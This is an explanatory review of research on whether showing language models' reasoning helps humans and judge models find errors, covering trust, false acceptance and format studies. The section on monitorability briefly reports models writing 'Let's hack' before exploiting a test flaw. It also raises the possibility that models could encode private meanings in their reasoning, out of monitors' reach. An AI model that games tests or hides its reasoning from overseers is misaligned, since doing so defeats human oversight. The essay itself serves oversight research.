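# Does Showing a Model's Reasoning Help Others Find Its Errors and Improve Its Results?

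## What is shown, to whom, and what would count as a benefit

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. The model can answer a sum straight away, or it can write out the steps first and then predict the answer from a text that includes them.

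Researchers wanted the steps because they raised accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight solved examples before each question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), solved 17.9% of the problems when the examples contained only answers and 56.9% when they included the working. Most models under 10 billion parameters did worse with the working than without it, because their steps were fluent but illogical. To find out where the gain came from, the team tested variations on a smaller model, LaMDA, which had improved from 6.5% to 14.3% with the working. LaMDA scored only 6.4% when a row of dots replaced the reasoning and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer, so the gain depended on writing actual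 steps before the answer.

Wei and colleagues mentioned that the steps might help people debug a model, but explaining the answer was not the aim, and they wrote that "interpretability is just a side effect". Later researchers devised other formats, such as a plan followed by its execution, or a list of subproblems. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, catalogued about two dozen formats and found that their inventors had judged nearly all of them by task accuracy. People now use the same formats as explanations, although hardly anyone had tested them for that purpose.

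Since 2024 developers have also sold reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without being prompted with examples. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), developers train these models by rewarding good final results, and the chain of thought is rewarded only for leading to them. The paper also explains why the text should have real content. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only from earlier to later layers while the model computes a single token. A long series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. This holds only for problems hard enough to need that memory. On an easy problem, the model may write steps it doesn't need.

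### What the reader sees

The generator is the model whose answer needs checking, and the judge is the person or model that decides whether the answer is right. Along with the answer, the judge may see the full trace (every intermediate token), a summary of the trace (usually written by a second model), or an explanation written after the answer. To write that explanation, the same model or another starts from the answer and argues for it.

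Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries and withhold the raw traces. This matters a lot for finding errors, because a summariser can drop the line that contains the mistake or correct it without indicating the change. An explanation written after the answer played no part in producing it, so it may never mention the step that went wrong.

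The judge's own ability matters at least as much. Someone who can solve the problem unaided hardly needs the reasoning, and someone who can't follow it gains nothing from it, except perhaps an impression that the model is competent. Any benefit should be largest for people between these extremes, which is why Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates to judge answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

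### From a visible error to a better result

Suppose a theatre sells 148 tickets on Friday, 267 on Saturday and 95 on Sunday, at £8 each, and someone asks a model for the total takings. The model writes that 148 + 267 = 405, that 405 + 95 = 500, and that 500 × 8 = 4,000, so it answers £4,000. The first sum should be 415, which makes the correct answer £4,080. Because £4,000 looks plausible, a judge who sees only the answer has to redo the whole problem to find out that it is wrong, while a judge who also sees the working can find the mistake by checking the first addition.

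Four things have to happen before the working improves the result:

1. The text has to contain evidence of the error. Had the model written only that it added up the three days and multiplied by the price, there would be no false line to find.
2. The judge has to notice the evidence. Three tidy lines ending in a round number are easy to skim.
3. The critique, the judge's statement of what is wrong and where, has to be right. A judge might blame the multiplication, or "correct" 405 to 425.
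4. Someone has to act on the critique well. A careless reviser could mend the first line and leave £4,000 at the bottom.

Each step can fail even when the others succeed. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* that weak judge models accepted more wrong answers when fluent reasoning came with them, which is a failure at the second step. Strong judges caught more errors but sometimes began to reject right answers too, which is a failure at the third.

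The losses at each step multiply. If each of the four steps succeeds eight times in ten, given that the earlier ones did, the process corrects about four errors in ten (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). The 0.8 is an invented figure, but the arithmetic is a reason to be careful with experiments that stop at detection. They cover only the first half of the process and don't show whether anyone ended up with a better answer.

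### Four properties of written reasoning

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when information travels from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, information goes straight from the prompt to the answer, and the text in between may look plausible without affecting the result. If the theatre question had come with a note saying that the accountant made it £4,000, and the model had copied this figure and then written three sums that led to it, the sums would be unfaithful. (Researchers test for unfaithfulness by planting such hints.) But a judge could still catch the error, because 148 + 267 is not 405, whatever the model's reason for writing it. Unfaithful working can therefore be useful for finding a wrong answer, though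 it would mislead anyone who wanted to know why the model gave it.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow and check the reasoning. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) distinguishes it from faithfulness, which concerns how far the model uses its reasoning. The two often go together, but faithful text can be illegible. Korbak and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could use ordinary tokens with private meanings, so that the answer depends on the text but nobody can decode it. They think current models mostly don't do this because so much of their training consists of human writing.

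A reader can also understand a step in a trace without being able to tell how much it affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's importance. They cut the trace off just before a step and had the model finish it many times, then did the same from just after the step. The step's importance is the share of runs that reach the original final answer from after the step, minus the share that reach it from before. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it had perhaps made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which did not change the share. Later it wrote that the error was perhaps in the coordinates of point A, and the share rose from about 52% to about 94%, because the model had found a wrong sign. Both sentences are in plain English and sound like someone checking their work, so a reader would have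 little reason to think one mattered more than the other.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) stresses that whether reasoning is valid is also a separate question. A model can rely on its steps even when they are bad. In an example from Wei and colleagues, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third go for a swim, another third go off to eat, and the model is asked how many remain. It worked out that 12 swam and 12 ate, then answered 12 without subtracting. The answer is right, but a careful judge who spotted the missing step might well reject it.

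Error verifiability is how far a justification helps a judge tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) introduced the term and a measure for it in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. Unlike faithfulness, it depends on who is reading. Tu and colleagues describe a model that was asked about the Green Day song "21 Guns". It placed the song on the wrong album in its opening lines, then reasoned coherently from that mistake to a wrong answer. The reasoning is legible and may be faithful. A fan of the band could suspect an error from the first lines, but other readers would see what looks like careful recall of facts and would probably be worse off for having read it.

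Monitorability is the broadest of the four. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor looks for unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies as well as mistakes. A system can be monitorable without showing any reasoning, for instance if it deletes the wrong files and leaves a log. When reasoning is shown, it doesn't have to be complete. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and a monitor that reads such a line can raise an alarm without understanding the rest. It is uncertain how long models' reasoning will remain useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from two admittedly imperfect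 proxies that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent. One of the proxies is how much a model can work out without writing anything down.

### The basic experiment, and why accuracy misleads

Most experiments on this question compare a judge's verdicts under two conditions. In the answer-only condition, the judge sees a question *q* and an answer *a* and decides whether the answer is right. In the answer-plus-reasoning condition, the judge also sees the reasoning *r*. Tu and colleagues write the two verdicts as *J(q, a)* and *J(q, a, r)* and treat their difference as the effect of the reasoning.

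The judge's own thinking can also affect the result. A judge model with room to think can solve the problem itself, so a researcher who allows thinking in only one condition will confuse its benefit with that of the justification. Zhu and colleagues had three judge models assess answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. Quick verdicts were right 55.0% of the time when the judges saw only the answer, and 84.8% when they also saw the justification. Judges that saw only the answer but had a short scratchpad to think in were right 85.0% of the time. On these problems, a little thinking by the judge improved accuracy as much as the generator's whole justification did. The 55.0% is low by design, since the team chose the problems so that quick answer-only verdicts would fail on about half of them.

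The base rate, the share of answers that were right to begin with, can be even more misleading. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a model is right on 90% of questions, a judge who accepts every answer is right 90% of the time but catches no errors.

Tu and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B answer 500 GSM8K questions, of which it got 94% right, and then used the same model as a judge. Its verdicts were correct 75.2% of the time without the reasoning and 94.6% with it. The reported percentages correspond to the following counts.

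| Qwen3-8B as judge | Answer only | Answer plus reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts, of 500 | 376 | 473 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 12 | 26 |
| Right answers rejected, of 470 | 112 | 1 |

When the judge could see the reasoning, it accepted nearly every answer. It stopped rejecting right answers, which is a gain, but it also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12. Its score rose by 19 points even though it became much worse at detecting errors. Tu and colleagues call this an illusion of improved alignment, using "alignment" to mean agreement with the truth.

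The remedy is to report both false acceptance, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and false rejection, the share of right answers that the judge rejects. In the table, false acceptance rises from 40% to 87% and false rejection falls from 24% to almost zero. Researchers can also balance the test set. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, so a participant who accepted every answer would score only 50%.

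A balanced set of right and wrong answers is good for measuring whether a judge can tell them apart, but it is a poor guide to what happens in use. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are right and that critiques lead to the repair of four of the ten wrong ones. Suppose also that the judge rejects one right answer in twenty, and that a trusting reviser replaces each of these with a wrong one. Revision then gains four right answers and loses 4.5, so it does slight harm overall. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the same rates would gain 20 and lose 2.5. The better the generator, the more harm false alarms do relative to the gain from repairs.

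### The rival use of the same effort

Using a more capable generator is another way to get fewer wrong answers. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, which involved no judge, PaLM's GSM8K score with chains of thought rose from 29.9% at 62 billion parameters to 56.9% at 540 billion.

The gain from showing the reasoning has to exceed what the same money would have bought elsewhere. The cost of checking includes the judge's reading, and Du and colleagues found that even a small reasoning model produced traces of hundreds of steps, sometimes more than a thousand. It also includes the revision and any special training that made the reasoning easier to check. A fair comparison fixes a budget per question and asks which way of spending it leaves the fewest errors. If checking triples the cost and raises accuracy from 90% to 93%, while a generator at three times the price reaches 95% without checking,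 the bigger generator is more accurate for the same money. If a cheap judge adds the same three points for a tenth more, checking is probably the better use of the money.

OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, but used more computing in total. Comparing only the accuracy of the two models would miss both the easier monitoring and the extra computing. Using human judges raises the cost steeply, since an hour of an expert's time costs as much as a great deal of extra computing.

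## Automated judges with and without the reasoning

Tu and colleagues compared the answer-only and answer-plus-reasoning conditions using four generators and ten judge models. The generators were three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. Two of the four question sets test factual recall. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google, and HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The other two sets test mathematics. They are GSM8K and MATH500, which contains competition problems. The team used 500 questions from each set, though not every generator and judge covered all four.

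The team classed the judges by how well they could answer Natural Questions themselves. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted as strong. The three Qwen3 models, two of Meta's Llama 3 models and two of Zhipu AI's GLM-4 models counted as weak.

The prompt told judges to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The team counted "uncertain" as a rejection, so some of the false rejections below may only reflect doubt. The judges also had to reply immediately, without writing any reasoning of their own. Zhu and colleagues found that a short scratchpad could help a judge as much as the generator's justification did, so these results may not hold for judges that can reason before answering.

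### Factual questions

Qwen3-8B answered 116 of the 500 questions in the Natural Questions sample correctly (23.2%) and 384 incorrectly. The paper reports the judges' errors as shares of all 500 answers, and the table converts these to error rates for six of the ten judges. For example, the Qwen3-8B judge wrongly accepted 38.2% of all answers when it saw no reasoning. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, its false acceptance rate was about 50%.

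| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama3-70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

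Claude's false acceptance rates are reconstructed here because the paper's main table appears to repeat Llama3-8B's rates in Claude's row, where they don't fit the other figures. Every verdict is either correct, a false acceptance or a false rejection, so subtracting the correct verdicts and false rejections from 100% gives the missing rate. The HotpotQA row has the same fault, but there the subtraction gives minus 0.2% when the judge has the reasoning, so at least one other figure must also be wrong. At most, that row shows that Claude accepted hardly any wrong answers on HotpotQA and rejected roughly four in five of the right ones.

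On Natural Questions, seeing the reasoning led all seven weak judges to accept more wrong answers and all three strong judges to accept fewer, though the drop for GPT-4o was very small. The Qwen3-8B judge switched from rejecting a wrong answer to accepting it on 34.0% of all answers. Claude did this on 0.6% of all answers and switched from accepting a wrong answer to rejecting it on 16.6%.

With the reasoning, Claude's agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but most of the answers were wrong, so almost anything that made a judge stricter would have raised its score. (A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%.) Claude caught 81 more wrong answers and rejected 40 more right ones. If half the answers had been right, the same rates would have lowered its accuracy from about 81% to 74%, GPT-4o's from 79% to 77%, and Qwen3-8B's from 67% to 55%. Of these four judges,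 only DeepSeek-V3.1 would have improved, from 73% to 76%. I would therefore be more cautious than the paper about the benefit to strong judges. The reasoning made them more likely to reject answers, but it is much less clear that it made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Mathematics

GSM8K distorts the agreement scores in the opposite direction. Nearly all the answers were right, so a judge can score well by accepting most of them, which is how the Qwen3-8B judge's score could rise while it caught fewer errors. The other judges fit the same pattern. When shown the reasoning, GLM4-32B had the highest agreement, 95.0%, but accepted 25 of the 30 wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest agreement, 70.0%, because it replied "uncertain" to 139 correct solutions, but it accepted only 11 wrong answers, fewer than any other judge.

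For a fairer test, the team took 70 right and 70 wrong answers by Qwen3-8B to MATH500 problems and gave them to six judges.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, of 70 | Right answers rejected, of 70 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37 → 59 | 8 → 0 | 67.9% → 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 → 61 | 4 → 0 | 80.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 52 → 49 | 14 → 2 | 52.9% → 63.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1 → 6 | 5 → 8 | 95.7% → 90.0% |
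| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 → 61 | 0 → 0 | 58.6% → 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 → 38 | 2 → 15 | 63.6% → 62.1% |

Each arrow runs from a judge's accuracy when it saw only the answer to its accuracy when it also saw the reasoning. Five of the six judges became less accurate, including all three strong ones. The only judge that improved was a weak one that had started close to chance. With 140 answers, a change of two or three points could be noise, but the drops for the two Qwen3 judges are far too large for that.

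The reasoning did help in one mathematical case. When Claude saw only DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to the GSM8K questions, it rejected 204 of the 478 right ones. With the reasoning as well, it rejected only 56, though it also accepted 6 of the 22 wrong answers, up from 3. A judge with no room to work out a problem itself can still follow the reasoning it is given, and here this mostly helped Claude confirm right answers.

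### Better-written reasoning from a stronger generator

DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning had a very different effect on the factual questions. The model answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions sample correctly, twice Qwen3-8B's share. When judges saw only the answers, GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers and Claude accepted 12%. When they also saw the reasoning, GPT-4o accepted 87% and Claude 63%. Overall, Claude's judgments matched the truth 90.0% of the time without the reasoning and 55.8% with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 did no better at judging its own answers, accepting 18% of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 94% with it.

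Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's chains look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, though they did not measure this directly. The judges rejected most of these wrong answers when they saw them alone, but stopped doing so after reading the reasoning. They had some grounds for doubt, then, which counts against the alternative explanation that a better generator fails only on obscure questions the judges know nothing about. A judge can therefore be strong enough to spot the errors in one model's reasoning and still judge another model's answers less accurately after reading its reasoning.

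### Changing the text and leaving the answer alone

Natural reasoning varies in many ways at once, so the team also edited it. They took Qwen3-8B's reasoning on a filtered set of Natural Questions, of which the model had answered 44.8% correctly, and inserted four sentences of general knowledge, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. These sentences were true but irrelevant to the question, so they disrupted only the flow of the text. In other versions, the team made some or all of them false, for instance by changing 365 days to 100.

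The true but irrelevant sentences, when placed at the beginning, cut the share of answers that the Qwen3-8B judge accepted from 91.0% to 61.0%, slightly below the 63.0% it accepted with no reasoning. The share fell from 48.6% to 18.4% for GPT-4o and from 24.4% to 1.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1, but only from 97.2% to 92.8% for Llama3-8B. False sentences usually lowered acceptance a little further, but adding more of them had no consistent effect.

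The position of the true sentences also mattered. When the same sentences came at the end, Qwen3-8B accepted 86.0% of answers and GPT-4o accepted 39.2%. Tu and colleagues compare this to how a human reader may dismiss a whole argument that begins badly but forgive a mistake at the end.

They conclude that both fluency and factual accuracy drive the verdicts, and that even weak judges can notice a problem if it is obvious enough. The acceptance figures also indicate that the judges were reacting to odd-looking text rather than finding errors in the answers. The inserted sentences didn't change any answers, and nearly half the answers were right. Since DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of all the answers, it must have rejected at least 98% of the right ones. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o rejected at least 59% of them.

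### Why a coherent mistake gets through

A judge needs some logic to check that a line follows from the lines before it, but it needs to know the subject to check that the line is true. If a chain starts from a false fact and reasons well from there, its only error is at the start. In the Green Day example, a judge that doesn't know which album "21 Guns" is on finds nothing wrong with the opening lines, and all the later lines are consistent with them.

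How strongly coherent reasoning suggests that an answer is right depends on how often wrong answers also have it. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of right answers come with coherent reasoning, and that 40% of a poor generator's wrong answers do. Coherence then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. If 90% of a better generator's wrong answers have coherent reasoning, the factor is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so coherence is almost no evidence that an answer is right. A judge that gives coherence the same weight in both cases will accept far too many of the better generator's mistakes.

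Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found this kind of difference between generators. They had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, always with the working visible. To keep the comparison fair, they measured error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. On the mathematical problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, and 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or got basic arithmetic wrong, while strong ones tended to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake. The difference appeared even though the judges wrote out their own reasoning before each verdict.

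Judges do much better when the error is a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a model rewrite one middle step so that it no longer followed. Three judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, saw the solution up to that step and had to say whether the step followed. They caught between 83% and 95% of the planted errors, but also flagged 10% to 30% of sound steps.

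The judges were much less reliable when they saw the whole solution with no hint about where to look. They reported an error in 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions and picked out the right step in only 56% to 68% of the altered ones. They were also poor at noticing gaps. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges still gave the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness, apparently because the remaining text read smoothly.

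### When the judge is weaker than the generator

People most want help checking answers when the generator is more capable than they are, or than any judge they can afford. The results so far are discouraging for that case, because a weaker judge is less likely to know the fact that would expose an error, and a stronger generator makes fewer careless mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how judging affected the final results. They drew 64 solutions to each problem, discarded those that the judge rejected, and worked out how many of the rest were right. With GPT-4o as the judge, the weak and middling generators gained most. On one group of fairly easy mathematical problems, filtering cut the lead of Google's Gemma 2 27B over the 9B version from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, so a good judge made up for most of the smaller model's disadvantage. The strongest generators gained at most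 about ten points, and for them GPT-4o was little better as a judge than Qwen2.5-7B.

Using a more capable judge is also only a partial remedy. On problems of medium difficulty, judges' accuracy rose steadily with their own ability to solve problems, but on hard mathematical problems it levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the generator's, and on hard problems their own answer was often wrong. These wrong answers appeared in 39.1% of the cases where judges rejected a correct answer to a hard problem.

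Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, are more optimistic. They had three leading models check their own solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematical problems. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly, and the researchers suggest that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the generator. However, a checker that approved every step would agree with the human annotators on exactly the steps that were right, so its score would equal the model's score for writing them. The result therefore shows only that the models judged better than a checker that approves everything. The experiment also did not test a weaker judge, since each model checked its own work.

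All ten of Tu and colleagues' judges are now well behind the strongest models. A current model would probably catch many of the errors that Qwen3-8B made, but generators have improved too, so the percentages above can't be applied to current pairs of judge and generator.

Some newer evidence comes from debate, in which a judge reads arguments from models more capable than itself, including criticism of the proposed answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on their baselines in code and logic only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 was above that level when judging Opus 4.6, as was Gemini 3 Flash when judging Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the judges that failed to improve did not engage with the critic's reasoning. A weaker judge can evidently benefit from a stronger model's arguments, but in a debate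 a critic points out the doubtful line, whereas the judges who read a single chain of thought had to find it themselves.

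## People who read the reasoning: error detection, trust and performance

A person checking a model's answer is often the weaker judge. People also get tired, skim long texts and misjudge how well they are doing, so results from judge models may not carry over to them.

Researchers studied how people respond to machine explanations well before models wrote long chains of thought. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues showed that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not the system was right. A team at the MIT Media Lab found that people moved further towards a false belief when a deceptive AI explanation came with a false verdict than when they saw the verdict alone. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for accepting a system's wrong output because of too much trust in it. Newer studies test whether showing people a model's reasoning reduces or increases overreliance.

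### Judging answers that readers can't work out themselves

Palod and colleagues split their high school graduates into five groups of 25. Participants judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to the exam problems and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict. One group saw only the answer, and a second also saw R1's full trace. A third saw a summary of the trace, and a fourth saw an explanation of why the answer was right, written afterwards by another model. The last group saw paired arguments from that other model for and against the answer being correct.

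| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Paired arguments | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

The difference between the two acceptance rates measures how well readers told right answers from wrong ones. It is zero for a reader who accepted both equally often.

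Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, by making them accept more right and wrong answers alike, and that only the paired arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped people tell them apart as much as the paired arguments did. The description better fits the explanation in favour, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The paired arguments did lead people to accept the fewest wrong answers, which would make them the better choice when acting on a wrong answer does more harm than ignoring a right one.

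Even that advantage is uncertain. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance, since each condition had only about 100 verdicts on wrong answers. The rises in accepted right answers are larger, and chance could only just explain them.

It is also unclear how the paired arguments would help. In the paper's example, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, but R1 had made none of them. A list like this may remind readers to be doubtful, but they still have to work out whether any of the objections apply.

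Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Among those who thought they might with more time, accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone, 61.7% with the trace and 64.0% with the paired arguments. Participants who said they couldn't solve it also did better with the trace than with the answer alone (58.9% versus 46.7%), but those who said they knew the answer immediately did worse with the trace (63.6% versus 80.0%). These subgroups are small, but the pattern partly fits the expectation that reasoning is most helpful to people who can follow a solution but can't produce it themselves.

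After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They found the explanation in favour helpful 83.0% of the time and the trace only 56.5%, although the explanation came from a model that had not produced the answer. Readers' feeling that they understood a trace was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. The reported percentages imply that readers who found a trace helpful accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, while those who found it unhelpful accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones.

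### The format people prefer and the format that helps

Lim and colleagues compared six formats with 50 participants recruited through class announcements at their university. GPT-5 solved 27 problems in arithmetic, factual recall and logic, and the team kept only problems that it got right in every format. They then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 traces from nine of the problems. Every participant checked one problem in each of the six formats, some with a planted error and some without, and either identified the faulty step or said there was none.

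| Format | Favourite of (50 people) | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority vote over several chains | 0 | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution (Plan-and-Solve) | 13 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Ordered subproblems (Least-to-Most) | 11 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Reusable template (Buffer of Thoughts) | 7 | 52.2% | 17.4% |

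Plans were the most popular format but did badly on both measures of checking, while plain reasoning did best on both. When asked which format made them most confident in a decision, 16 people chose plans, 15 chose subproblems and 4 chose plain reasoning. Sixteen people said subproblems best supported critical evaluation, although this format produced the most false alarms.

The contrast is real but smaller than it first appears. Plans beat plain reasoning as the overall favourite by two votes. Each participant checked each format only once, so the false-alarm rates fit roughly 2 false alarms on 26 sound traces for plain reasoning and 5 on 24 for subproblems, a difference of three people. The difference in locating errors between plain reasoning and plans is too large to dismiss as a few people's answers, but it rests on only a handful of planted errors per format, and one well-hidden error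 could account for much of it. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so they could find an altered line by comparing versions, which is impossible when a model gives a single answer.

A larger experiment found that the preferred format was also the most useful. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 125 people to one of four layouts and asked them to check ten solutions to grade-school word problems. With ordinary text, participants detected 73.5% of errors and took 64.7 seconds per problem. The detection rate was 80.6% when the text appeared one step at a time with colour-coded numbers, 82.5% when the solution was laid out like a short computer program, and 85.6% when it was drawn as a diagram with arrows between quantities. Participants also checked the diagrams fastest,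 at 57.9 seconds per problem, and liked them best.

The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Lim and colleagues prompted GPT-5 separately for each format, so the wording, length and detail of the reasoning changed along with its structure. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues kept the same steps and changed only how the screen displayed them, making it easier to trace where each number came from. But their pool of solutions contained 450 with errors and only 50 without, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. Neither experiment shows whether any of these formats would help when finding an error takes more than arithmetic or careful reading.

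### Flawed reasoning for the same answer

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the answer fixed and varied the quality of the reasoning. Each of the 68 participants checked six factual claims. In one example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the model's answer is no. The sound reasoning places Miami in Florida, while the flawed reasoning first places it in California, then places it on the Atlantic and reaches the same conclusion.

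Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones. If all the answers were right, as in the Miami example, the flawed rationales raised the share wrongly rejected from 6% to 14%. Readers reacted to the quality of the reasoning, but the experiment can't show whether this would have helped them reject wrong answers.

The team also ended some rationales with a sentence expressing the model's confidence or doubt. Acceptance was 96% after a confident sentence and 84% after a doubtful one, compared with 91% with neither. This 12-point difference is larger than the 8-point effect of a factual or logical error, although the sentence contained no information about the claim itself. It made no significant difference whether the rationale appeared immediately, after a delay or only when readers pressed a button.

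Several participants said they used the rationales to check the model's logic. One valued the working "because then I could see where the bad information was coming from". Their acceptance rates suggest that they also responded to the model's tone.

### Solving problems with a model's help

People often want a model's help to solve a problem rather than to grade its answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logical reasoning questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult the model at least once per question, through a chat window beside the questions, and could ask it as much as they liked. The team chose questions that the models answered correctly half the time.

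| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved, of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Questions people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People in all three groups did better than the model alone. Those who read full traces solved about 0.7 fewer questions than those who saw only answers, but thought they had done just as well. Summaries did not clearly change scores. Both summaries and full traces raised trust.

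The result for full traces is less certain than the one for summaries. GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries, but it doesn't show its full traces, so Fernandes and colleagues used the smaller model gpt-oss-20b for that condition. The smaller model matched GPT-5's score on the chosen questions, but it may have written less clearly or made more convincing mistakes. Readers of full traces also had to press a button to see the model's answer. The researchers point out that the button should have encouraged people to think for themselves, which makes the lower score more surprising.

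In the cleaner comparison, scores with summaries and with answers alone differed by 0.07 of a question out of ten. Given the spread of scores, any true benefit of the summaries was probably no more than about a quarter of a question. The summaries also did not help people recognise their own mistakes. With or without summaries, when one of a participant's correct answers was paired with one of their wrong ones, they were more confident in the correct answer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

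Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found the opposite on real LSAT questions. They gave 80 people ten questions each, along with answers that were right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only the answers scored 48.5%. Those who also read explanations by ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5%, better than the model's 60%. They followed right answers 89.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the answer-only group, and replaced wrong answers with the right one 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5%. Explanations by human experts raised the score only to 55.5%.

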